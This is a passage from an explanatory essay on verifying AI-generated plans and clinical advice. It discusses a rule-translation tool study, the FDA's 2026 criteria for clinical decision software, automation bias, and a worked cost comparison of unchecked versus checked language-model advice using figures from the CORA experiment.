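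Most of these failures probably came from translation, not from the model checker. Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with versions written by hand. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking. Its translation required only that this happen at some point, so a plan that provided the snack after dinner would have passed. Four of the 36 rules lost part of their meaning in a similar way. Showing users an English version of each rule evidently did not prevent every mistake. The translator was a small model, LLaMA 7B, and a current one would do much better. Another language model had to translate each plan before the model checker could read it.

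In a second study, six professionals used U-Define for their own work. They included a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience and an accountant who manages research grants. The participants relied mostly on hard rules, such as budgets, deadlines and regulations, and often left the soft rules blank. This is encouraging for formal checking, because a program can test the rules that mattered most to them.

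Both studies collected people's opinions of the tool and the plans, but neither measured whether the plans were better or whether people became better at rejecting bad ones. The CORA experiment suggests that people's opinions can differ greatly from these outcomes.

### The FDA's test for software that advises doctors

US law already separates software that advises a doctor from software that effectively decides. The FDA, the agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, explained how it applies the law in guidance issued in January 2026. Software for clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes device regulation, if it meets four criteria:

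1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

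The FDA can regulate software that fails a criterion as a device, but failing does not mean the software is banned. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the two resulting categories "non-device" and "device" software. Software that advises patients directly counts as a device because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

The fourth criterion is close to a test of whether the person deciding can detect a bad plan. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also show the professional what information about the patient is missing or unknown. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because the professional has too little time for a review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce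 device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and test results, but the rules would apply if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

A conventional program that warns of drug interactions easily meets the fourth criterion, because its basis is a written list in which a doctor can look up the entry. A classical planner would also do well, because a doctor can inspect both its world model and its plan. The basis for a language model's recommendation is less clear. The model can cite sources and explain its answer, so the doctor can review the evidence for the recommendation. But the maze experiments showed that the text a model writes need not describe how it reached its answer, so the doctor cannot review that process.

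That may be enough if the evidence is good and the doctor reads it well. But the criterion requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis, not that the review work. CORA's users had sources to review, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The guidance discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, mainly as a problem of urgent decisions, and cites a single conference paper from 2004 for this. The physicians who used CORA were answering test questions, without urgent decisions to make.

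The FDA is considering a different approach for generative AI, which includes language models. It published a discussion paper in August 2026, summarised in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Under this approach, the agency would rank software by how strongly it directs the user, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. This makes most sense when errors show up quickly and can be reversed.

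The paper is neither a rule nor a draft rule, and Covington expects that formal policy may take months or years. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### What it costs to insist on proof

Everything so far favours caution, but refusing unverified advice also has a drawback. The person asking usually has no proven plan to use instead, and a plan that a busy person makes alone has errors too.

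*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health, the Kenyan network where the randomised trial later took place. A language model reviewed clinicians' decisions as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians had to look again at decisions marked red. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although no one had proved any of its advice correct. Given the later trial, we should not assume that fewer errors meant healthier patients, but that trial provided no evidence of serious harm.

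Requiring a person to decide has its own drawback, since a person working with a model may do no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a second trial, on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and again they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI also improved doctors' results, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

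In the CORA experiment, the physicians alone got 215 of the 736 answers wrong. With CORA they got 128 wrong, 105 that they had wrong from the start and 23 that they changed from right to wrong. The reported figures imply that CORA itself was wrong in 92 cases. The physician's first answer was also wrong in 44 of these and right in the other 48.

Suppose an ordinary error costs 1 unit, and an error that replaces a correct decision costs *k* units. The second kind might cost more if, for instance, the advice leads a doctor to abandon a safe routine treatment for a risky one. The total losses are then:

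- 215 without advice;
- 105 + 23*k* if physicians see the advice and decide;
- 44 + 48*k* if they always follow the advice.

A fourth option is to show physicians only advice that has passed a check that never approves wrong advice. No such check exists for dermatology, but suppose one covered half the questions and physicians responded to the advice as they did in the experiment. They would correct half as many errors, 55 instead of 110, and they would see no wrong advice, so the loss would be 215 − 55 = 160.

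| Policy | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Physician decides after seeing unchecked advice | 128 | 174 | 335 |
| Always follow unchecked advice | 92 | 188 | 524 |
| Only checked advice, available for half the questions | 160 | 160 | 160 |

If all errors are equally bad, the physicians would have done best to follow CORA every time, without insisting on a check. At *k* = 3, the partial check is best, and a physician's judgement is better than always following CORA. Unchecked advice becomes worse than no advice when *k* exceeds 110/23, or about 4.8, so it is worse at *k* = 10.

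Coverage matters as much as *k*. If all errors are equally bad, a check would have to cover at least 79% of the questions for checked advice to lead to fewer errors than unchecked advice. If no check exists, requiring one effectively bans advice, which in this example would raise the number of errors from 128 to 215.

These figures are illustrative. They come from test questions rather than real patients, physicians might accept correct advice more readily if they knew a check had confirmed it, and real checks probably cover the easier questions first. *k* is the hardest number to obtain, because it depends on rare, serious mistakes that a study of 46 physicians may not include.

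Still, *k* often varies in ways that people can recognise in advance, so they don't need one policy for every decision. A clinic could use unchecked advice when choosing between two mild creams and require a second doctor's opinion before surgery. The haulier can check every five-action delivery plan with almost no effort, so there is no reason to skip the check. For Perseverance, the check also covered the whole route, and a bad plan could have led to the loss of the rover.
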